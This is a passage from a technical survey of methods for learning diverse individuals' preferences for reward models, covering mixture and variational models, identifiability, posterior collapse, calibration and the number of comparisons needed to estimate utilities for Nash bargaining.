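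One test of EM-DPO used simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with answers drawn from their country's response frequencies. EM-DPO's best-matching policy for each country averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for one policy trained on everyone and 74.0% for policies trained with the countries known. Knowing the true types improved accuracy by only one percentage point over the single policy, so this test provides little evidence about how well EM can find them.

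### PAL and positions between prototypes

A membership probability of 50% means that someone is equally likely to belong to either of two types, not that their tastes lie halfway between the two. As the person makes more choices, the probability normally moves towards 0 or 1, even if neither type describes them well.

Suppose Dana goes on to answer 100 questions and picks the warm answer 60 times. If the two original types are equally common and pick the warm answer 80% and 30% of the time, the odds that she belongs to type 1 are about 6,200 to 1. The model therefore assigns her almost entirely to type 1 and gives her a utility gap of 1.39, although her own choices imply a gap of log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. A hierarchical Bayes estimate would have moved closer to the gap implied by her choices as she answered more questions.

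Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow people to be in between. PAL learns K prototypes and describes each user by K non-negative weights that add up to one. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point, the weights place the user's own ideal point among them, and answers are better the closer they are to it. In the other version, a user's reward is a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. With Dana's two types as prototypes, a weight of 0.56 on the first gives

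0.56 × 1.39 − 0.44 × 0.85 ≈ 0.40,

which is close to her own gap. Someone who picks the warm answer 95% of the time still can't be represented, because their gap of 2.94 is larger than either prototype's. For a new user, the developer fits only the weights, as with shared features.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, in which a majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for users in the training data and 91.6% for new users who had each supplied ten choices. P-RLHF, the embedding method of Li and colleagues, reached 91.0% for users in the training data and 55.3% for new users. The large gap for new users is expected, since P-RLHF gives them all the same embedding. The simulated users fell into exactly two groups, divided by a simple rule, so the test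 shows that PAL can find types when they exist, but not that real annotators fall into types.

### Mixtures that sort prompts

A mixture can also fit data without annotator identities, but its components may then have nothing to do with people. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study mixture-of-experts reward models, in which a small network called a router reads the prompt x and gives each expert k a weight πₖ(x). The loss for a single choice is

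−log Σₖ πₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, chosen answer) − rₖ(x, rejected answer)).

This resembles the mixture likelihood, except that the shares depend on the prompt and there is no product over each annotator's choices. The data don't link choices by the same annotator, so the router can only learn differences between prompts.

In ordinary training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the loss. The first favours using few experts per prompt, the second favours using all the experts across many prompts, and the third penalizes experts whose judgments are correlated. They trained five experts on a public dataset covering academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. They labelled each expert with the most common category among the validation prompts where its weight was highest. In the test data, 84.8% of an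 expert's top prompts belonged to its category, compared with 60.8% after ordinary training. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The separated experts were easier to recombine. In another test, the researchers kept 20 experts fixed and adjusted only the router, using 50 choices that reflected a single criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy across seven criteria rose by 25.8 percentage points to 72.1%, compared with a rise of 9.6 points with ordinary training. On PersonalLLM, which uses reward models to simulate users, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, though ordinary training slightly reduced it. Such experts may be useful components of an individual reward model, but an expert on cooking questions doesn't represent a group of people who could take part in a bargain.

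### When choices identify the types

EM returns K types whether or not the data determine them. A mixture is identifiable if, with unlimited data, only one set of reward functions and shares fits, apart from relabeling the types or adding a constant to all of a type's rewards. For anonymous pairwise choices, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable when there are at least five options, meaning that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible parameters. Fang and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Xia that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not identifiable. The two results are consistent because Zhao and Xia's counterexample is one of these exceptions.

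Recovering two types from pairwise win rates requires at least five options, because with fewer there are more unknowns than equations. With n options, the unknowns are n − 1 utility differences for each type and the share of people in each type, which is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each pair of options has one win rate, which gives n(n − 1)/2 equations. Four options give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine.

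Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof rewrites them as polynomials and uses computer algebra to check one population. Its win rates fit only the true parameters, or those parameters with the two types swapped. A result from algebraic geometry extends this to almost every population with five options, and each further option adds linear equations that almost always have one solution. By the same count, three types would need at least seven options, but the paper leaves mixtures of more than two types open.

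The theorem assumes that the win rates are known exactly and that people compare the same few options, so it does not show that a realistic amount of data is enough. Its exceptions also include populations that matter for bargaining. Chidambaram and colleagues consider people whose rewards are weighted sums of features, half with weights w and half with the opposite weights −w. Every pair of answers splits 50–50, whatever w is. Within a larger population, any balanced pair of opposed groups likewise affects the win rates exactly as an equal number of indifferent people would. If the groups are only approximately balanced and opposed, the types may be identifiable in theory, but only from tiny differences between the observed win rates and those that indifference would produce.

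A third option can break the tie. Suppose that three answers have −1, 0 and 1 units of warmth, and that half the population has a weight of 2 on warmth and the other half −2. If each person picks their favourite of the three, the middle answer wins with probability

1 / (e² + 1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12,

compared with 0.33 if everyone is indifferent. Picking one answer out of three links two comparisons by the same person.

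Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem by Fox and colleagues that generalizes this. If infinitely many people each choose once among three options, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights, without any assumption about the number of types. This holds when extreme tastes are sufficiently rare, the features vary freely around zero, and people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see.

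The experiment tested EM-DPO on three artificial personality types, two of which were exact opposites and each made up 30% of the population. Every simulated person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". When people chose between two phrases, EM-DPO's accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% for the opposed types. With three phrases, it rose to 58.4% for both, but fell slightly for the third type, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained on plentiful data with known types reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap.

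Three-way choices are necessary only when each person chooses once. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied pairwise choices from one person identify that person's weights, though the number required grows with the number of features. Finding a few types requires fewer choices from each person, and *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* describes earlier methods that rely on several comparisons known to come from the same type.

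### What a mixture offers a bargaining rule

A mixture supplies a short list of parties, each with a reward function and a population share. The bargaining rule doesn't need to know which person belongs to which type. It does need the shares, because the ordinary Nash product would count a type with 5% of the population as much as one with 60%. If every person is a party and has the utility function of their type, the rule maximizes

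Πₖ (gain of type k)^(sₖ).

Dividing a type into two identical halves then leaves the result unchanged.

Each type's reward still has an arbitrary zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a formula that combines the types' rewards for an answer ranks answers the same way for every choice of zeros only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out multiplying the raw rewards. It does not rule out Nash's product, which multiplies the types' gains over the disagreement point, because the arbitrary constants cancel when the gains are calculated.

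The number of types, K, can affect who benefits from the chosen policy. Suppose that 50% of people gain 1 from policy A, 40% from policy B and 10% from policy C, and that each person gains nothing from the other two policies or from disagreement. With three types, the weighted rule selects a lottery that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With two types, the model might group the supporters of B and C together. That type would rank B first, because most of its members do, and the rule would give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The supporters of C would get nothing, and including them in the type would raise B's probability from 0.4 to 0.5.

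Developers usually tune K, the number of types, for predictive accuracy, which is a poor test of who should count as a party. If a separate type would raise accuracy for 2% of annotators from 40% to 70%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points, which developers could easily miss on a validation set. Conversely, careless annotators may form a separate type with a nearly flat reward function. Since Nash's rule is unaffected by the unit of each utility scale, it would give this type's tiny, accidental differences in reward the full weight of its population share.

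Even with a sensible K, a model that sorts people into types can miss differences within a type. In the earlier case, half the population values A, B and C at 1, b and 0, and the other half at 0, b and 1. Suppose that within each half, 60% of people value the compromise B at 0.8 and 40% value it at 0.2. Everyone in a half ranks the answers in the same order, so they may look like one type. If the model gives each type the average value for B, 0.56, Nash's rule chooses B for certain, because a coin toss between A and C is worth only 0.5. With each person's own utilities, the rule would choose B only a third of the time and the coin toss otherwise, because 40% of people value B much less than the coin toss.

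## Variational models that infer a person's tastes from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which describes each person by a vector z that can vary continuously. VPL therefore avoids giving everyone in a type the same utilities, as a model with fixed types does. It trains a neural network to infer z from a handful of the person's choices, so a developer doesn't have to fit personal weights again for every new person.

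### The encoder and the reward function

VPL consists of two networks. The encoder reads a set of labelled pairs from one person and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z. Together these define a normal distribution q(z), which represents what the choices suggest about the person's tastes. The decoder reads an answer s, together with its prompt, and a vector z, and outputs a reward r(s, z). For a given z, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

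P(a over b, given z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)).

In the version for chatbots, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector. A small network then combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each pair and merges the results into the distribution q(z). The decoder scores new answers using a z drawn from this distribution.

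To adapt the model to a new person without further training, the developer collects a few of their choices, runs the encoder once and inserts the resulting z into the reward function. Li and colleagues' user embeddings can't adapt to new people this way.

### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each person's choices, averaged over all the tastes the person might have:

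log ∫ p(choices | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before the model has seen any choices. Mixed logit has the same integral with weights in place of z. With a neural network inside it, the integral is too expensive to compute, so VPL maximizes a quantity that can't exceed it, the evidence lower bound:

E[log p(choices | z)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q. The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the person's choices well from the encoder's z, so it trains both networks. The second penalizes the encoder for moving q away from the prior, which discourages it from drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence. The bound falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between q and the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. For a fixed decoder, raising the bound therefore moves q towards the posterior.

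To illustrate the terms with Dana's three choices from the earlier example, suppose that z can only be type 1 or type 2, each with a prior probability of 50%. Her choices have a probability of 0.128 under type 1 and 0.063 under type 2, so the natural logarithm of the average of these two probabilities is −2.35.

| Probability that q gives to type 1 | First term | KL penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
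| 50% (the prior) | −2.41 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 67% (Bayes' rule) | −2.29 | 0.06 | −2.35 |
| 100% | −2.06 | 0.69 | −2.75 |

Being certain that Dana is type 1 predicts Dana's choices best but incurs a large penalty. The bound is highest when the probability of type 1 is 67%, where it equals the true value.

In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight, ω, which they tune. In their chatbot experiments, Poddar and colleagues also changed the encoder's input, giving it some of a user's choices while the decoder predicted a different one. They repeated each choice four or eight times with different sets of the user's other choices, and found this essential for datasets with more users.

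### Results with constructed users

Poddar and colleagues knew of no large, realistic dataset of preferences from diverse individuals, so they constructed the users for their chatbot experiments. In the simplest dataset, two kinds of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. On pairs that compare cats with dogs, a VPL model built on GPT-2 predicted 100% of choices correctly, while a pooled model predicted 63%. This test is easy because the encoder received one to four of the user's own choices between cats and dogs, and the users never made mistakes, so a single choice was enough to identify the user's kind.

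A harder dataset used scores that GPT-4 gave the answers in UltraFeedback. Each of four simulated users always preferred the answer with the higher score on a different criterion: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. Given two to eight examples, VPL predicted 61.5% of their choices, against 53.5% for the pooled model. With only the helpfulness and honesty users, and only pairs on which they disagreed, VPL predicted 74.8% and the pooled model 49.8%.

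VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the example choices at test time. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, it only matched the pooled model. In simulated control tasks, VPL also inferred which of ten places in a maze a user wanted a robot to reach, and where each of 100 users wanted a bowl placed.

These were advances over a single reward function in 2024, but they mostly test whether the encoder can identify which of a few known users made the choices. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, so a model could score 100% while getting their relative sizes badly wrong.

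### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal more about z than others. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about z. Suppose a person is equally likely to be either of two types. If one type picks the first option 90% of the time and the other type 10%, the person's choice provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the type. If both types pick it half the time, the choice is just as hard to predict but reveals nothing about the type.

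Poddar and colleagues sample many candidate sets of questions and run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set. They select the set with the highest information gain, treating all patterns of answers as equally likely. In the control tasks, policies based on these questions performed as well as policies based on twice as many randomly chosen questions.

VPL selects its questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same set. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure that adapts the questions to each user as they compare screen designs. After each response, the procedure uses Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the users in its training data, then selects the question with the highest expected information gain. This can avoid questions that earlier responses have made redundant, though *Inference-Time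 Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) notes that such Bayesian methods often need many questions in practice.

For a bargaining rule, the benefit of well-chosen questions depends on the decoder. Such questions quickly locate a person among the tastes the decoder can represent, but if the decoder assigns the wrong utilities to people with those tastes, the questions don't correct that error.

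### Replacing rewards with win probabilities

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. This is likely because their simulated users never made mistakes, so their choices put no upper limit on the gaps between rewards. The scale then depends partly on when training stops.

Their remedy replaces each reward with an average probability of winning:

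r′(a, z) = average over b in C of σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)),

where C is a set of comparison options, 1,000 of them in the control tasks. This is a Borda score within one person, the smoothed percentile from the analysis of pooled models. It keeps the person's ranking and puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, but it changes the ratios of differences that make a utility function cardinal.

Suppose that someone's utilities for three options are 0, 2 and 10, and that C consists of the same three options in equal shares.

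| Utility | Position between worst and best | Average win probability | Position after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.206 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.460 | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.833 | 100% |

The middle option was much closer to the worst than to the best, and now it is almost halfway between them. Its new position also depends on C. If 80% of the comparisons were with the worst option and 10% with each of the others, it would be 64% of the way from worst to best. If 80% were with the best option instead, it would be 14% of the way.

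This can change the outcome of a bargain. Suppose Fay values A, B and C at 0, 2 and 10, and Gus values them at 1, 0.7 and 0. Disagreement is as bad for each of them as their worst option. B gives Fay 20% of her maximum gain and Gus 70% of his, for a product of 0.14. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them 50%, for a product of 0.25, so Nash's rule selects the coin toss. After the change, B appears to give Fay 41% of her maximum gain. Gus's figure stays at 70% because the logistic curve is almost straight over his small utility differences. Nash's rule now selects a lottery with an 84% chance of B and a 16% chance of C, and the product of the true gains falls to 0.19.

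Subtracting each person's lowest reward and dividing by the range would also put everyone between 0 and 1, without changing any ratio. Poddar and colleagues tried dividing rewards by their maximum, which also preserves ratios. This worked about as well as win probabilities for a simulated robot arm, but less well in the maze. Win probabilities may therefore be a good choice for training a policy, but a developer who wants utilities for bargaining should use the original rewards.

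### When the model ignores z

VPL's decoder may learn to ignore z, so that everyone gets the same reward function, as in a pooled model. This failure, known as posterior collapse, is easy to miss. Kim and Kim (2026) report it in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and detect it by counting active units, the coordinates of z whose estimated mean varies noticeably from user to user.

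The table gives their results with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on versions of the UltraFeedback data with two and four types of user. Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) is their own method.

| Model | Accuracy, two types | Active units, two types | Accuracy, four types | Active units, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
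| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights tested and with a smaller Llama model. Its accuracy was always about 57%, the same as the pooled model's. The original result may still be right, because Poddar and colleagues used an older language model and set the KL penalty to zero for this dataset. The test data also seem to differ. In the original two-user test, two equally common users disagreed on every pair, so a pooled model couldn't beat 50%, but here it reached 62.6%.

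The two-type results also show that a high share of active units doesn't mean z helps to predict users' choices. VPL had 91% of its units active, so z varied between users, but VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model.

Scarce data is one cause of collapse. In Dana's example, using her three choices raises the lower bound by only 0.06 over leaving q at the prior, so training only weakly favors using them. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study systems in which people's choices stay on their own devices, in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. They argue that when each device holds few choices, the penalty dominates the first term.

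The penalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because with two types, VPL collapsed when Kim and Kim set the penalty's weight to 0.0000003 but not when they made it ten times larger. They suggest that noisy feedback makes the encoder's early output unreliable, while the decoder can already predict many choices from the text of the answers. Once the decoder ignores z, nothing opposes the penalty, so even a very small one pulls q back to the prior.

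In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) also observed collapse outside chatbots, in longer and more complex simulated control tasks.

### Swapped choices

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from a test in which they reverse every choice a user has made and give the result to the encoder as if it came from a new person. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing someone's choices is equivalent to multiplying their utilities by −1, so the encoder should place the two people far apart. In a working model, the mean μ of q changes sign and its spread stays the same, whereas in a collapsed model q hardly changes.

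SPL turns this pattern into an extra loss:

½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + (η/2)[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)],

where ℓ contains the logarithms of the variances, the primes mark the values for reversed choices, and η sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is smallest when the means point in opposite directions, and the second when the log-variances point in the same direction.

SPL also passes z through a normalizing flow, a series of reversible transformations that can turn a normal distribution into one with several peaks. It uses z to rescale and shift the vector that represents each answer, which gives z a more direct influence on the reward.

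The flow seems to matter most. With four types of user, the swap loss alone left VPL collapsed at 57.2% accuracy, while the flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%. Adding either of the other two components to the flow gave 62.1%. Using all three gave 62.2%, so the swap loss, which gives the method its name, added only 0.1 percentage points to the other two.

SPL still reached 61.4% accuracy with a smaller model when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. But when the encoder had only two to four choices from each user, accuracy fell to 58.1%, against 56.9% for a pooled model. Most of SPL's advantage disappeared with so little feedback, when a method that infers tastes quickly would be most useful.

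### Shared styles as a prior

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with the weighted sums of shared reward functions used in earlier methods. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), turns each choice i into a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, then combines these into one distribution for the user:

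v = 1 / Σᵢ (1/vᵢ), μ = v Σᵢ (μᵢ/vᵢ).

A choice with a small variance counts for more, and every additional choice reduces v. The model also learns several preference styles, such as directness or empathy, each with its own reward function and normal distribution in the same space as the users. A style's rewards get more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's.

VRF's prior is a mixture of these style distributions, so the KL penalty pulls the estimate of a user's tastes towards the styles found in the population. A standard normal prior pulls every estimate towards the same point. As with other forms of shrinkage, the estimates are still less accurate for people whose tastes match none of the styles.

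Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PersonalLLM's simulated users. For new users in the most diverse version, VRF predicted 95.1% of choices, compared with 90.5% for a pooled model and 86.9% for VPL. Replacing the mixture prior with a standard normal one reduced VRF's accuracy to 91.4%, so most of its advantage over the pooled model depended on the prior. On real annotators' choices, its lead over the pooled model shrank to about two percentage points or less. Once the language model has processed the choices, VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

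Koo and colleagues also use a mixture prior, built from the distributions inferred for other people, and a loss that pushes users towards separate prototypes. Half of their simulated users cared only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness. They trained a language model on the inferred rewards, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a fixed baseline. For new users, the model won 63.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91.2% on harmlessness, against 49.3% and 75.2% with ordinary VPL. They had set the number of prototypes to two to match the data, but a developer wouldn't know the right number for real users.

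### Is the posterior's spread an error bar?

Measuring how uncertain each person's utilities are could help when applying a bargaining rule. A developer could draw many values of z from q, compute the utilities for each, and check whether the bargaining rule picks the same policy every time. This works only if the spread of q is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time.

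The penalty weight ω affects how uncertain q appears. If q can take any shape, the lower bound with weight ω is highest when q is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power 1/ω. This is the posterior for someone who made each choice 1/ω times. With ω = 0.1, Dana's probability of being type 1 would rise from 67% to 99.9% on the same three choices. Poddar and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 for the pets and zero for UltraFeedback. With a weight of zero, the bound has no term that keeps q spread out, so it is highest when q puts all the probability on whichever z predicts the choices best. The spread may still show which users are harder to infer, but its size can't serve as an error bar.

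VRF's formula has a different weakness. The network computes each vᵢ from one choice at a time, so v can't increase when a person's choices contradict each other. Two choices with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.5 give a combined variance of 0.25, the same as if their means were equal. This is correct for some simple statistical models, but it means a small v doesn't show that the person has consistent tastes.

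Lee and colleagues test only the calibration of the predicted choice probabilities. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the pooled model. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes this kind of calibration from that of the bounds around a prediction. Predicted probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even when the model has no information about individuals, as when a pooled model predicts 50% for a population split evenly between opposite tastes.

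A direct test is to simulate people whose tastes are known. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) describes the procedure for other models that use an encoder. The researcher draws tastes from the prior, simulates choices, computes the posterior and counts how often its intervals contain the true values. The researcher can also rank each true value among random draws from the posterior. If the posterior is correct, every rank should be equally likely.

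Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, tested the coverage of a method that uses no encoder. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of 16 to 29 known criteria, and approximate the posterior for the weights by sampling. Their 90% intervals were for the weights multiplied by the person's consistency, not the weights alone, and contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

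The result shows that the calculation works when the assumed model and prior are right, but good coverage doesn't make the intervals informative. Intervals taken from the prior, before seeing any choices, would also have 90% coverage in this test, and this many comparisons narrowed them only slightly.

Coverage is also an average over people. In Carla's population, weights on warmth have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After four questions about warmth, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.76, so a 90% interval extends 1.24 either side of the estimate. If everything is approximately normal, such intervals contain the true weight 90% of the time overall. But coverage is 99% for someone at the population mean, 58% for someone two standard deviations away, and 17% for someone three away. A developer who relied on these intervals would be overconfident about the people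 with the most unusual tastes, whose interests a bargaining rule is supposed to protect from the majority.

Even a perfect posterior for z would cover only part of the error in a person's estimated utilities, because it assumes that one of the decoder's reward functions fits the person and measures only the uncertainty about which one. If none fits because nobody with similar tastes was in the training data, more choices can narrow q around a wrong utility function. A developer could check for this by training several decoders on different samples of annotators and comparing the utilities they give the same person, though decoders that share a mistake would still agree.

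## How many choices a cardinal estimate needs

Even if a reward model has the right form for a person, that person may not have made enough choices to determine how large their utility differences are. Learning which of two answers someone prefers takes much less data than learning how strongly they prefer it, as the simplest case shows.

### One person and one pair

Suppose that Hugo picks answer a over answer b with probability p, and that he makes this comparison d times with independent errors. The share of times he picks a has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/d). A small change in p changes the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. The standard error of the estimated log odds is therefore about

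√(p(1 − p)/d) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(d·p(1 − p)).

If p = 0.75, the true difference is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Ten repetitions give a standard error of about 0.73, so an estimate of 0.4 or 1.8 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 530 repetitions, and halving it to 0.05 would take four times as many.

It is much easier to find out which answer Hugo prefers than how strongly he prefers it. With nine repetitions, there is a 95% chance that most of his choices favour a, and the chance of a majority for the wrong answer falls roughly exponentially with the number of choices. But the standard error of the estimated utility difference is still 0.77 at that point, which is 70% of the difference itself.

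A bargaining rule uses ratios of utility differences, so relative error matters more than absolute error. A relative error of 10% would take about 440 repetitions at p = 0.75 but 10,000 at p = 0.55, because a mild preference is small compared with the noise. Stronger preferences need fewer repetitions up to about p = 0.92, which takes about 230. The number rises again to 480 at p = 0.99, because the estimate then depends on counting rare mistakes.

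These errors are large enough to change the outcome of a bargain. In the earlier example with a compromise B between two extremes, Nash's rule selected B when B was worth 60% of the best outcome to each side, and a coin toss between the extremes when B was worth 40%. Suppose that Hugo picks B over A 75% of the time and C over B 75% of the time, which puts B halfway between A and C. After ten repetitions of each comparison, the estimate of B's position has a standard error of about 0.24, which is too large to tell 40% from 60%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 220 repetitions of each comparison.

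### Are repeated answers independent?

If Hugo remembers what he picked last time, or is in an unusual mood that day, his errors are no longer independent. If any two of his d answers have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 0.1(d − 1) times what it would be with independent answers. His 530 repetitions would then be worth fewer than ten independent ones, and asking more questions of the same kind would hardly help.

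In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how consistent people are. They invited back 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. In each trial, participants talked in parallel with four language models, then rated the conversations on a slider and ranked them. The ratings and the ranking put the same model first in 68.8% of trials. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.57, which means about 79% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties.

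If people pick their preferred option with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so we would expect this agreement rate if p were 88%. The true figure could be lower, because participants gave both judgments in the same sitting and may have remembered the first. It could also be higher, because some of the disagreement may come from the difference between rating and ranking.

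A researcher could wait several weeks before repeating a question, so that people forget their first answer. This works only if their tastes stay the same in the meantime. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited it. That is encouraging, but someone who still wants factual and polite answers can change their mind about which of two particular answers they prefer.

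Developers usually avoid exact repetition and ask different questions that vary the same features, as with Carla's four questions about warmth. Memory then matters less, but the estimate depends on identifying the right features. If the warmer answers are also longer, asking more questions will make the estimate more precise, but it will still combine the preference for warmth with any preference for length.

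### Why averages need fewer repetitions

Ranking options by their mean utility in a population requires far fewer repetitions from each person, because random errors in different people's estimates cancel out. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao calculate the number needed for a large sample of contexts, each made up of one user and one task. In each context, the user compares one pair of language models d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in mean utility between any two models. Because the number of contexts can be as large as necessary, d only has to be large enough to control bias, the error that averaging over more people doesn't remove.

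The obvious method divides each user's log odds by β to get a utility difference, then averages the results. Since true differences can't exceed 1, it cuts any larger estimate down to 1, which creates a bias. Suppose β = 1 and a user's true difference is 1. The method cuts estimates that are too high but leaves those that are too low, so with ten repetitions the average estimate is only 0.74. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of repetitions, so making it smaller than Δ can take on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions.

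The bias mostly affects people with strong preferences, so it can reverse a ranking. If 20% of people gain 1 from option a instead of b and 80% lose 0.22, the mean gain is 0.024. With ten repetitions per person, the average estimate is −0.010, however many people take part.

Aiyer and Shao describe several ways to correct this. In the simplest, a wins W of the d comparisons, and the estimated difference is

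(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

Unlike the log odds, this is finite even if a wins every time. Its expected value, multiplied by β, is the sum of the first d terms of the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k.

The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions only needs to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ). In the example with a true difference of 1, ten repetitions give an average estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.74. Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

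However, the constant in front of the logarithm depends on β. The lower bound on the error that may remain is proportional to tanh(β/4)ᵈ/d. Ignoring the division by d, each extra repetition reduces this bound by about 75% when β = 1, but by only 1.3% when β = 10. A population of very consistent people may therefore still need many repetitions.

### Accurate averages, inaccurate individuals

The corrected estimates are accurate only on average. For people whose true difference is 1, ten repetitions give individual estimates with a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging over 10,000 such people reduces the standard error of the mean to 0.007 but doesn't make each person's estimate any less uncertain.

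Another method in the same paper uses a random number of the comparisons in each context and gives the later terms of the series extra weight to make up for using them less often. In simulations with five language models, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context on average, even when Δ was as small as 0.002. If it stops after one comparison, it estimates the user's utility difference as 1/β if they picked a and −1/β if they picked b, however strong their preference is. These estimates are right on average, but they would be useless as the utilities of two people in a bargain.

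Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone has the same β and that the statistician knows it. Under this assumption, Ana and Ben from the earlier example would get the same estimated utility gap however many times they repeated their choices, although Ben's gap is twice Ana's. This error distorts mean utility but doesn't affect Nash's rule, which doesn't depend on each person's unit. Nash's rule would be affected only if consistency varied within one person. For example, if Hugo chose more carefully on some topics than on others, the ratios within his estimated utility function would change.

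### Sharing information between people

A reward model has to predict differences between many answers, so it estimates several weights for each person instead of one gap. Suppose that a person's reward is a weighted sum of r known features and that the model fits the weights to n of their choices without shrinkage. For pairs like the ones they compared, the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences is about

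r / (n·p(1 − p)),

where p(1 − p) is averaged over the comparisons. This is r times the error for a single pair after the same number of choices. With five features and a typical p of 0.75, an error of 0.1 in the predicted differences takes about 2,700 choices, and an error of 0.5 takes about 107.

A developer normally has to learn the features too, for example as five combinations of the 1,000 numbers with which a network represents each answer. Zhong and colleagues analyse how much it helps to learn them from everyone's choices together. There are M parties, each of which is a person or a group, and each party makes n comparisons. The representation has F features, and every party's weights lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root mean squared error in each party's predicted reward differences, over its own comparisons, is at most a constant times

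√{[r² + F·r²·log(F)/M + log(M/δ)] / n}.

The second term is the error from learning the shared subspace, divided among the parties. The last term lets the bound hold for all parties at once. Estimating each party's F weights separately gives an error of about √(F/n), again up to a constant.

When F = 1,000, r = 5, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms in the square brackets are 25, 173 and 10, for a total of 208, compared with 1,000 for separate estimation. If the omitted constants were equal, sharing would give the same accuracy with about a fifth of the comparisons. With 10,000 parties the total would be 55. With 100 parties it would be about 1,760, so the bound for the shared method would be worse than the one for separate estimation.

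We can't convert these totals into a number of questions, because the constants are unknown and may differ between the two methods. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than F + log(M/δ), which in this example means well over 1,000 comparisons from each party. The members of a large group could supply that many between them, but few individuals would. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who has made 20 choices, though the method may still work for them.

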